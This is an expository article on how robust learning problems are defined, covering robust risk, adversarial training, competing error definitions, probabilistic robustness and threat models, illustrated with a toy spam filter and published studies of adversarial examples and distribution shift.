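# How robust learning problems are formulated: perturbation sets, threat models, distribution shift and adaptive adversaries

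## What a definition of robust learning has to specify

Robust learning is the branch of machine learning that studies predictors that stay accurate when the data in use differ from the training data. The difference may arise by chance, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or by design, as when a spammer rewrites a message to get it past a filter. To guarantee accuracy, researchers must specify exactly which differences the guarantee covers. They have several competing ways to do this, all of which start from the ordinary theory of supervised learning and change different parts of it.

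### The ordinary problem

In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner receives examples, each pairing an input x with its correct label y, and returns a predictor h that labels any new input. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) lists the three ingredients of such a problem as a distribution over pairs (x, y), a loss function and a hypothesis class.

A toy spam filter shows all three. The filter scores each email by the number of its words on a "bad" list ("lottery", "pills") minus the number on a "good" list ("meeting", "invoice"). It marks the email as spam if the score reaches a cutoff, and the learner chooses only that cutoff. The distribution D is the stream of mail. The loss is 1 if the filter classifies an email incorrectly and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis class H, the set of predictors under consideration, contains one filter for each possible cutoff.

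The risk of a filter is its expected loss, here the probability that it mismarks a random message. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because D is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead picks the member of H with the lowest average loss on the training sample. Suppose the sample holds six legitimate messages with scores −3, −3, −2, −2, −1 and 0, and four spam messages with scores 2, 2, 4 and 6. Cutoffs 1 and 2 make no mistakes on it, so ERM returns one of them.

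The usual reason to expect a cutoff that worked on ten old messages to work on new ones is the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* that traditional learning algorithms are based on this assumption, but that it rarely holds once a model is in use.

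Under that assumption, some learners can be proved "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that, given enough examples, the learner's predictor has risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. For example, if some cutoff separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly, a learner can use the lowest spam score in its sample as the cutoff. It then errs only on spam that scores lower. For such spam to make up more than 5% of all mail, the sample must have contained none of it, and with 90 messages the chance of that is below 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. So 90 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, whatever the distribution.

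The number of examples needed to learn a class H depends on its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have d = 1, because one message can fall on either side of a cutoff, but no cutoff marks the lower-scoring of two messages as spam and passes the higher-scoring one. If the learner could also set a separate weight for each of 1,000 words, d would be 1,001. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and ERM is then enough to learn it. The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the size of the largest set of predictors for which every pattern of labels is produced by some input. For cutoffs, d* is also 1, since no message is spam under a high cutoff and legitimate under a low one.

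Throughout, the theory also distinguishes realizable from agnostic problems and proper from improper learners. A problem is realizable if some member of H has zero risk, and agnostic if the learner cannot assume this. A proper learner must return a member of H, here a cutoff, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a rule that flags only scores between 3 and 8.

### Two ways the assumption fails

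In 2013 two groups showed that someone who chooses the test input can make a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they chose. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", though they were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The group named such inputs adversarial examples. Many also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different images.

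Random sampling would hardly ever find adversarial examples. On a small network for handwritten digits, deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Testing on independently drawn examples therefore does not reveal the problem.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They fixed a maximum distance from the original file and minimised the detector's maliciousness score within it. Later definitions kept the fixed maximum distance. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this procedure as the first demonstration of evasion by optimisation, ahead of the work on deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to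 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters with a few edits that left the message readable. Theorists are still working on the neural-network case, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the 2013 observation about those networks.

The assumption can also fail without an attacker. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York reached 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 on patients of the US National Institutes of Health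 (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both institutions reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Part of the reason was the patient mix. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a network could identify which of these hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined data. Recognising the hospital therefore helped a great deal on the combined data but didn't help in Indiana. The two single-hospital networks showed no significant drop in Indiana, although the test was weak because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there.

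Commercial products have had the same trouble. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis predictor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external evaluations and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The second version, which each site tunes on its own records, reached 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). But the score threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

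The photograph and hospital examples violate the same assumption in different ways. In the photograph example, someone who could query or inspect the network altered images one at a time, each by a tiny amount. In the hospital example, the whole population changed by an amount nobody had bounded, and no one was trying to cause errors. Protection against one kind of change may not carry over to the other because, as Zhao notes, a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural shift does not imply.

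### Robust risk and adversarial training

For the altered photograph, the standard repair is to change the risk itself. Let U(x), the perturbation set, contain every input that an adversary may substitute for x at test time. For images the usual choice is a norm ball, meaning all images within a fixed distance of x. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines the robust risk of a predictor h as

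$$R_U(h; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sup_{z \in U(x)} 1[h(z) \neq y]\right].$$

The indicator 1[h(z) ≠ y] equals 1 if h mislabels z and 0 otherwise. Its supremum over U(x) equals 1 if h mislabels any permitted z. Robust risk is therefore the probability that h mislabels at least one permitted perturbation of a random example. If U(x) contains only x, robust risk equals ordinary risk.

The matching version of ERM is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample S:

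$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \sup_{z \in U(x)} 1[h(z) \neq y].$$

In the spam filter example, a spammer can make up to k edits to a message. Each edit misspells one bad word or adds one good word, which lowers the score by one. Honest senders do not edit, so U(x) contains only x for their messages. The share of robust errors on the ten training messages is as follows.

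| Edits allowed (k) | Cutoff 1 | Cutoff 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With two edits, the two spam messages scoring 2 can evade a cutoff of 1. RERM therefore selects a cutoff of 0, which catches them but wrongly flags one legitimate message. ERM would never select this cutoff. With three edits, the two spam messages escape at either cutoff, so lowering it to 0 only adds a false alarm. The best cutoff thus depends on the adversary's budget, and a larger budget does not always call for a stricter filter. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against attack strength because the classifier that is more accurate without an attack may perform worse under one.

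For a filter with one adjustable number, RERM is a matter of counting. For a neural network it is out of reach, and practitioners approximate it by adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the task as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

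Here θ stands for the network's weights, 𝒮 for the set of allowed changes δ, and L for a smooth loss that replaces the count of errors, because a count has no useful gradient. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, and an outer step, which updates the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed input. The inner search starts somewhere in 𝒮, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into 𝒮 if the nudge has left it, and repeats. In 2017, against the strongest attacks tested, this method gave more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

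The inner step is the weak point because its search can miss a harmful perturbation, so the measured robust error is only a lower bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches will rarely do much better, but the team concedes that such searches could still miss an isolated point with a much higher loss.

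### The choices behind every formulation

The definition of robust risk makes several choices, some of them implicit. The perturbation set specifies what may change and by how much. The supremum is taken with h fixed, so the adversary moves last and has perfect knowledge of the predictor. Other formulations make these choices differently, and the spam filter can illustrate each.

| Choice | The filter above | Other settings |
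|---|---|---|
| What can change | The text of a spam message, after training | The training mail; the whole mix of mail |
| By how much | At most k edits per message | Any rewriting at all; up to 1% of the training mail |
| Who moves when | The learner fixes a cutoff, then the spammer edits | Both choose at once; each keeps answering the other |
| What the adversary knows | The word lists and the cutoff | Only which earlier messages got through |
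| What counts as an error | A mark that differs from the original message's label | A mark that is wrong for the edited text |
| What the learner may output | A cutoff, hence "spam" or "not spam" every time | Any rule; a filter that may answer "unsure" |
| What the result is compared with | The best cutoff under the same attack | A perfect filter; the same filter before the change |

Real spammers have tried most of these settings. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled bad words and padded messages with good ones, which is the attack in the toy filter. In 2005 spammers began to put the whole text into an attached image. No budget of word edits covers that change, so a filter with a perfect guarantee against ten edits per message would have had no guarantee against image spam. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added random noise to the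 images.

Attackers can also target the training mail. SpamBayes, a real filter, learns a spam score for each word from how often the word occurs in spam and in other mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reviews work by Huang and colleagues (2011), who designed messages that, once in the training data, raise the spam score of every word in the dictionary. The filter then starts to block legitimate mail. SpamBayes also has two cutoffs, where the toy filter has one, and returns "unsure" for scores between them. Any definition of robustness for such a filter has to penalize "unsure", because otherwise the filter could avoid every error by always returning it.

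Sometimes the mix of mail changes even though no spammer is involved. If the filter is moved to a hospital, legitimate messages will get higher spam scores because they often mention pills. A limit on edits per message describes this change poorly. It is more natural to define a set of possible mail distributions, called an uncertainty set, and require low risk on the worst of them.

What the adversary knows can matter as much as the budget. Suppose a spammer can add only two words to a message and must guess which words are on the good list, with each guess right half the time. A message scoring 2 then gets past cutoff 1 only if both guesses are right, a one-in-four chance. The expected error on the ten messages is 0.05, compared with a robust error of 0.2. Robust risk is the safe figure to use if the word lists might leak, but it overstates the expected error fourfold if they cannot. The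 order of moves matters less here, because lowering the score is the spammer's best move against any cutoff, but it can change the outcome in more complex games. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* also covers a 2012 model of spam filtering in which both sides act without seeing the other's move.

A definition also has to specify what the learner's robust risk is compared with. If all mail looked like the ten messages, the ordinary problem would be realizable, since cutoff 1 makes no errors. With two edits allowed, it is no longer realizable, because every cutoff has a robust risk of at least 0.1. A learner in Montasser's agnostic setting succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk is within ε of the lowest that any cutoff can achieve. Adhikarla and colleagues instead use "robust" to mean that performance stays consistent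 between training and test data. They accept that a model that does badly on both still counts as robust. A filter that mismarked every message would therefore meet their definition, even though its robust risk would be 1.

Most early theory assumed one combination of settings and looked for better algorithms within it. Montasser's thesis varies the settings from chapter to chapter, and one of its explicit aims is to find problem formulations that capture practical challenges. In some chapters the learner has a full description of the perturbation set U, while in others it has only an attack procedure that returns harmful perturbations. In one chapter, test examples arrive in a batch, so the learner can study them before labelling any. Another drops the perturbation set and allows arbitrary test inputs, but the learner may decline to answer.

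## What counts as an error on a changed input

Robust risk compares the predictor's label for a changed input with the correct label of the original input. This works when a spammer misspells "lottery", because the message is still spam. But if the spammer deletes enough of the sales talk, the message becomes harmless, and robust risk still counts an error when a filter correctly lets it through. Other definitions treat such cases differently, and the choice of definition can change which classifier is best.

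### Three definitions

Let c be the true labelling rule, so c(x) is the correct label of the original input x and c(z) that of a changed input z. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction h(z) with. The last column below gives the paper's names for these definitions. The names "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball" come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019).

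| Definition | Error if some z in U(x) has | Also called |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in the ball | h(z) ≠ c(x) | Corrupted instance |
| Exact in the ball | h(z) ≠ c(z) | Error region |
| Stability | h(z) ≠ h(x) | Prediction change |

Under each definition, the risk is the probability that a random x has such a z. Constant-in-the-ball risk is the same as robust risk. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" to mean constant in the ball.

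An example shows how the three definitions differ. Inputs x are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the true label is + exactly when x is at least 0, and an adversary may move x by up to 0.1.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + when x ≥ 0 (the true rule) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Always + | 50% | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| + when x ≥ 0.05 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |

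The true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 10% because a tenth of all inputs lie within 0.1 of zero. The adversary can move each of these across zero, where the correct label changes. The rule correctly changes its answer, but this definition counts the new answer as an error. Exact-in-the-ball risk is 0% because the rule is compared with itself. The stability figure is also 10%, but it measures only how many inputs lie near the boundary, and would be the same if the rule had every label backwards.

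The classifier that always answers + is wrong on half the inputs. Moving the inputs adds no errors under constant in the ball, but under exact in the ball it adds the 5% of inputs between 0 and 0.1, because the adversary can move them below zero, where + is wrong. The stability figure is 0% because the answer never changes, so a classifier can be perfectly stable without having learned anything.

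The third classifier misclassifies only the inputs between 0 and 0.05. Its constant-in-the-ball risk equals that of the true rule and of every other cutoff between −0.1 and 0.1, so minimising this risk does not favour the true rule over the other cutoffs. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is five times its ordinary risk, because the adversary can move any input within 0.1 of the misclassified interval into it.

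The stability and constant-in-the-ball definitions are closely linked. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into the ordinary error and a boundary error. The boundary error comes from inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an adversary can push across its decision boundary. For the three classifiers above, the ordinary error plus the boundary error is 0 + 10, 50 + 0 and 2.5 + 7.5.

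If no permitted change alters the true label, the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions are equivalent. If h also labels every original input correctly, the stability definition is equivalent to both. Diochnos and colleagues consider both conditions reasonable for photographs when the changes are too small for people to notice, but point out that the conditions do not hold in general.

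Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that constant-in-the-ball risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least twice the radius apart. A classifier with zero risk in this sense can still be wrong on changed inputs. Suppose that inputs between −0.25 and 0.05 never occur. A cutoff of −0.1 then has zero constant-in-the-ball risk, but the adversary can move an input from 0.06 to −0.04, where this classifier wrongly answers +.

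### What each definition costs

Most experiments use constant in the ball because an ordinary test set is enough to estimate it. The experimenter needs the label of each original input and the classifier's predictions on the changed ones. Exact in the ball also requires the true label of every changed input, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that experimenters usually do not have these labels.

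The constant-in-the-ball definition is convenient, but it counts correct predictions as errors when a small change to the input changes the true label. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any chosen bit changes the correct answer, so the true parity function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% against an adversary who can flip one bit.

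A larger radius has a similar effect on the interval example. The true rule's constant-in-the-ball risk equals the radius, so it is 60% at a radius of 0.6. The classifier that always outputs + stays at 50%, so it has a lower risk than the true rule at any radius above 0.5. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the adversary may replace the input with any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer then has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true rule still has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk.

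A different problem with exact in the ball is that the data may not contain what the learner needs to know. Suppose the true rule for spam is either "contains *lottery*" or "contains *pills*", and in all real mail the two words appear together or not at all. The learner cannot tell the rules apart, however many examples it sees. This would not matter for ordinary risk, which is zero for both rules. But an adversary who may add or delete one word can turn any message into one that the two rules label differently. Whatever filter the learner returns is wrong about that message under one of the rules. Its exact-in-the-ball risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

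Gourdeau and colleagues generalise this argument. They show that if nothing is assumed about the distribution, a learner with a reasonable (polynomial) number of examples cannot learn any class of rules under the exact-in-the-ball definition, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. The only exceptions are classes with at most two rules that disagree on every input. Assumptions about the distribution can make learning possible. They also show that when inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, a learner can learn rules of the form "all of these bits are 1" if the adversary flips at most on the order of log n bits, but not if the number of allowed flips grows faster.

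For rules of this form, called monotone conjunctions, Diochnos and colleagues calculated how many bits an adversary must flip on average to succeed. Suppose the true rule requires 5 particular bits to be 1, and the learned rule requires those 5 and 95 others. A random string has about half of the 100 bits set to 1, so changing the learned rule's output takes about 50 flips on average. The learned rule therefore looks very robust under stability. Under exact in the ball, the average is at most 6, because a few flips satisfy the true rule while the learned rule still outputs "no". The example is realistic in that FIND-S, a classic algorithm for learning conjunctions, often returns rules that are much too long.

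The same team proved that, under exact in the ball, an adversary can raise any classifier's risk on uniformly random strings of n bits from 1% to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits when n is 10,000. Their bounds do not cover images or speech. The team still recommends exact in the ball as the default definition, with the other two as approximations when nobody knows the true label of z.

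In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) propose a compromise. A change counts against the classifier only if a reference labeller, such as a person, gives x and z the same label and the classifier is right about x but wrong about z. They count ordinary errors separately. On the interval, the adversarial risk is 0% for both the true rule and the classifier that always answers +, and 5% for the cutoff of 0.05. Adding the ordinary risk brings the totals to 0% for the true rule, 50% for the classifier that always answers + and 7.5% for the cutoff, so the true rule ranks first.

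Suggala and colleagues attribute the conflict that other researchers had claimed between robustness and accuracy to the old definition. They prove that if the reference labeller is a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible ordinary risk, then any classifier minimising ordinary risk plus any multiple of their adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. The same holds under the "constant in the ball" definition if the Bayes classifier never changes its answer within the radius of a real input. The proof assumes that the learner can choose any function, and the trade-off returns if the reference labeller makes mistakes.

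### Changes that alter the true label

These distinctions matter in practice if the perturbation sets in use contain changes that alter the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that some do in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations.

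The attack tries to make an image that people read as a new digit while the model keeps its old answer, which is the reverse of the usual attack. For a given digit, a program finds the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moves the original towards it within the allowed distance. One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the changed images, mixed with untouched digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

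When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded in changing the digit in 37% of its images, and the hand edits succeeded in 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. A 3 can therefore become a 5 within a perturbation set where the constant-in-the-ball definition still requires the answer "3".

The team then tested a model proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but matched the human labels 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even on some images where the change has made that label wrong.

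Robust training seems to make this problem worse. On the program's successful changes of size 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended model with 60% robust accuracy at that size by the usual measure, agreed 8% of the time. Networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 also did worse than the undefended one. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. When Tramèr and colleagues added shifted and rotated digits to the training data, it helped somewhat, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

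A smaller radius would exclude these changes, but also harmless changes of the same size. In one of the team's examples, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes a photograph by the same Euclidean distance as random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible. A distance measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve the problem in principle, but the team proves that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had such a measure could label every new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

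### Radii that depend on the input

A less ambitious fix keeps the distance measure but lets the radius vary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, first ask when a single radius is safe. They define the margin rate Φ(r) as the probability that a random input lies within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary. If Φ(r) is at most ε, the classifier with the lowest robust risk has ordinary risk within ε of the best possible. On the interval, Φ(r) equals r, so a radius of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

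Going slightly over a safe radius can greatly increase the error. Suppose half of all inputs sit at −0.1 with label − and half at 0.1 with label +. At any radius below 0.1, a cutoff at zero makes no errors. At any radius above 0.1, the two balls overlap, so no classifier can satisfy the requirement at both points. The best it can do is satisfy it at one, for instance by always answering +, which is wrong on half of all inputs. Chowdhury and Urner prove that jumps of this size can occur even when the classes are cleanly separated.

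A single radius may also be smaller than necessary in one region and already as large as possible in another. One example has four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and lie 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) have different labels and lie 1.1 apart. The left pair limits a uniform radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 stays at least 0.1 from every point, but it passes much closer to (1, 0.9) than necessary.

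The paper's alternative requires h to be correct at x and to give the same answer throughout the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier's answer doesn't change. The Bayes classifier is unknown, so the paper estimates the radius as a fixed fraction of the distance from x to the nearest training point with a different label. With a fraction of one half, balls with different labels never overlap, and the radii in the example become 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The paper proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points from these balls still converges to perfect accuracy when labels are deterministic. It conjectures the same for other learners, and its experiments use only synthetic data.

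*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) aims for the most robust classifier that is as accurate as the Bayes classifier. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that on CIFAR10 photographs, a common radius of 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. Its method gives each image its own radius and achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than standard adversarial training.

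These estimates can fail because the training data may contain no examples of the dangerous changes. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not include their altered digits, since its digits are centred and straightened. A radius set by the nearest training digit with a different label could therefore be too large. No radius can separate the pineapple from the noise either, since both lie at the same distance from the same photograph. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore make the limit depend on direction as well, allowing smaller changes towards training images of other classes.

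### How many changed inputs must be right

All the definitions so far count an error if even one permitted change succeeds. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that this makes classifiers overcompensate for rare events, and propose to tolerate failure on a small fraction ρ of the perturbation set. Let μₓ be a probability distribution over U(x), for example the uniform one. The probabilistically robust risk is

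$$R^{\rho}(h; D) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\Pr_{z\sim\mu_x}[h(z)\neq y] > \rho\right].$$

The inner probability is the fraction of the ball that h mislabels. The input counts as an error only if this fraction exceeds ρ.

In 2021 Rice, Bair and colleagues had proposed a sliding scale instead, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. They raise the loss at each z to a power q, average over the ball and take the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the average, and as q grows it approaches the worst case. If a fraction p of the ball is mislabelled and each mistake has a loss of 1, the result is p^(1/q). For an input with 1% of its ball mislabelled, the criteria give the following losses.

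| Criterion | Loss |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 |
| Probabilistic, ρ = 0.05 | 0 |
| Probabilistic, ρ = 0.005 | 1 |
| Average (q = 1) | 0.01 |
| q = 2 | 0.10 |
| q = 10 | 0.63 |
| q = 100 | 0.95 |

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear meaning for a user and that the q-th root is hard to compute during training, whereas ρ is the share of the ball on which the classifier may fail. When they tested whether classifiers were right on 99% of the ball around CIFAR10 images, their training method beat every alternative by six percentage points and took much less computation than adversarial training. They also prove that in high-dimensional settings a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on unchanged inputs as the Bayes classifier.

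High-dimensional geometry helps explain that result and shows its limits. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers. In a Euclidean ball of that dimension, a flat boundary only a tenth of the radius from the centre cuts off less than a millionth of the volume. A classifier with such a boundary passes at any practical value of ρ, yet an adversary can cross the boundary using a tenth of the allowed perturbation. Similarly, the digit network that Szegedy and colleagues attacked resisted random noise but not deliberate changes.

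The probabilistic criterion therefore suits changes that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise. An attacker can search for inputs that cause errors. If these make up 1% of the ball, even random guessing has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 tries, and an attacker who can follow the gradient may need far fewer. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, treat the choice between average, quantile and worst case as one of several settings to tune. They found that the best robustness method varied with the task, the performance measure and the validation data.

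Tolerating a few failures does not guarantee that a proper learner can learn a hypothesis class. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ below 1 there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistic criterion, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary norm balls with the uniform distribution. This means one claim by Robey and colleagues, repeated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), cannot hold for every class. They state that their problem needs only as many examples as ERM, while worst-case robustness can need arbitrarily many.

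Their construction uses the sharp threshold at ρ. Take m inputs, all labelled +, whose balls do not overlap. Every predictor in the class mislabels the same patch in each ball. This patch makes up exactly a fraction ρ of the ball, so it alone does not make a predictor fail. Each predictor also mislabels tiny patches of its own in some of the balls, which pushes the mislabelled fraction above ρ and makes it fail on those inputs. The class contains one predictor for every possible choice of balls, so every pattern of passing and failing on the m inputs occurs. Yet the predictors' labels differ only on their own patches, which keeps the VC dimension at 1 or below. A proper learner must pick one of these predictors after seeing only part of the distribution, and the pattern on the rest can be anything. They prove that for any sample size m and any proper learner, there is such a class and a distribution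 on which some predictor has zero risk, while the learner's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Raman and colleagues also show that the difficulty disappears if the loss rises gradually with the mislabelled fraction instead of jumping at ρ. If the slope of the loss is bounded, ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension with close to the usual number of examples. The plain average meets this condition. So does a loss that rises linearly from 0 when none of the ball is mislabelled to 1 when 2% is, which gives the input with 1% mislabelled a loss of 0.5. Steeper slopes weaken the guarantee, so a loss that closely approximates the threshold may need many more examples. The theorem does not cover the loss p^(1/q) for q above 1, because its slope is infinite at p = 0.

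## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can do

An attacker's success depends on what they want, what they know and what they can change, and a threat model states all three. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one either no experiment can show that the defence fails or any experiment can. They also hold that an attack outside the stated model does not break the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a Euclidean length of 1.5, a successful change of length 3 suggests that the claim is of limited use but does not disprove it.

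### Goals and knowledge

An untargeted attacker wants any error, which is what robust risk counts. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label t and needs a permitted z with h(z) = t, so robust risk can overstate the danger from a targeted attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of an intruder who tries to get past face recognition into a secure building. Suppose the system knows 100 people, 10 of whom may enter. If the intruder can pass for any of five people in the system, but none of them may enter, an untargeted attack succeeds but the intruder still can't get in.

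An intruder trying to fool a face recognition system only wants the door to open, while the system's owner wants every face identified correctly. Goodfellow therefore warns against assuming that the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, as worst-case formulations do. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs classified as harmless, not about harmless programs classified as malicious.

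Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as "white-box", meaning full access to the model, or "black-box", meaning at most the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. Many cases fall in between, since an attacker may know the task, the learning algorithm or the network's architecture, and may see only the predicted label or also the probabilities. Papers also use these labels inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes a paper by Shan and colleagues that uses "white box" for an attacker who knows everything about the model except its training data. Hui and colleagues call nearly the same attacker "gray-box".

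An attacker with no access to a network can still fool it, because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. Goodfellow reports an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2016) in which images designed to fool four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and 6%, depending on which of the five was left out of the design.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs. For example, the secret can be random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A fixed vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they observe.

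A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one who can make the same changes. But assuming full knowledge can overstate the threat, as it would for the spammer who had to guess which words were on the good list. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, since such attackers are more common.

### Five kinds of room for action

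Robust risk describes an attacker's capabilities by a set U(x) of permitted changes, which assumes that the attacker starts from a given input x. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five action spaces, only two of which require the attacker to start from an input that someone else chose.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
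|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that no person can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise worn past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | Spam, malware |
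| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

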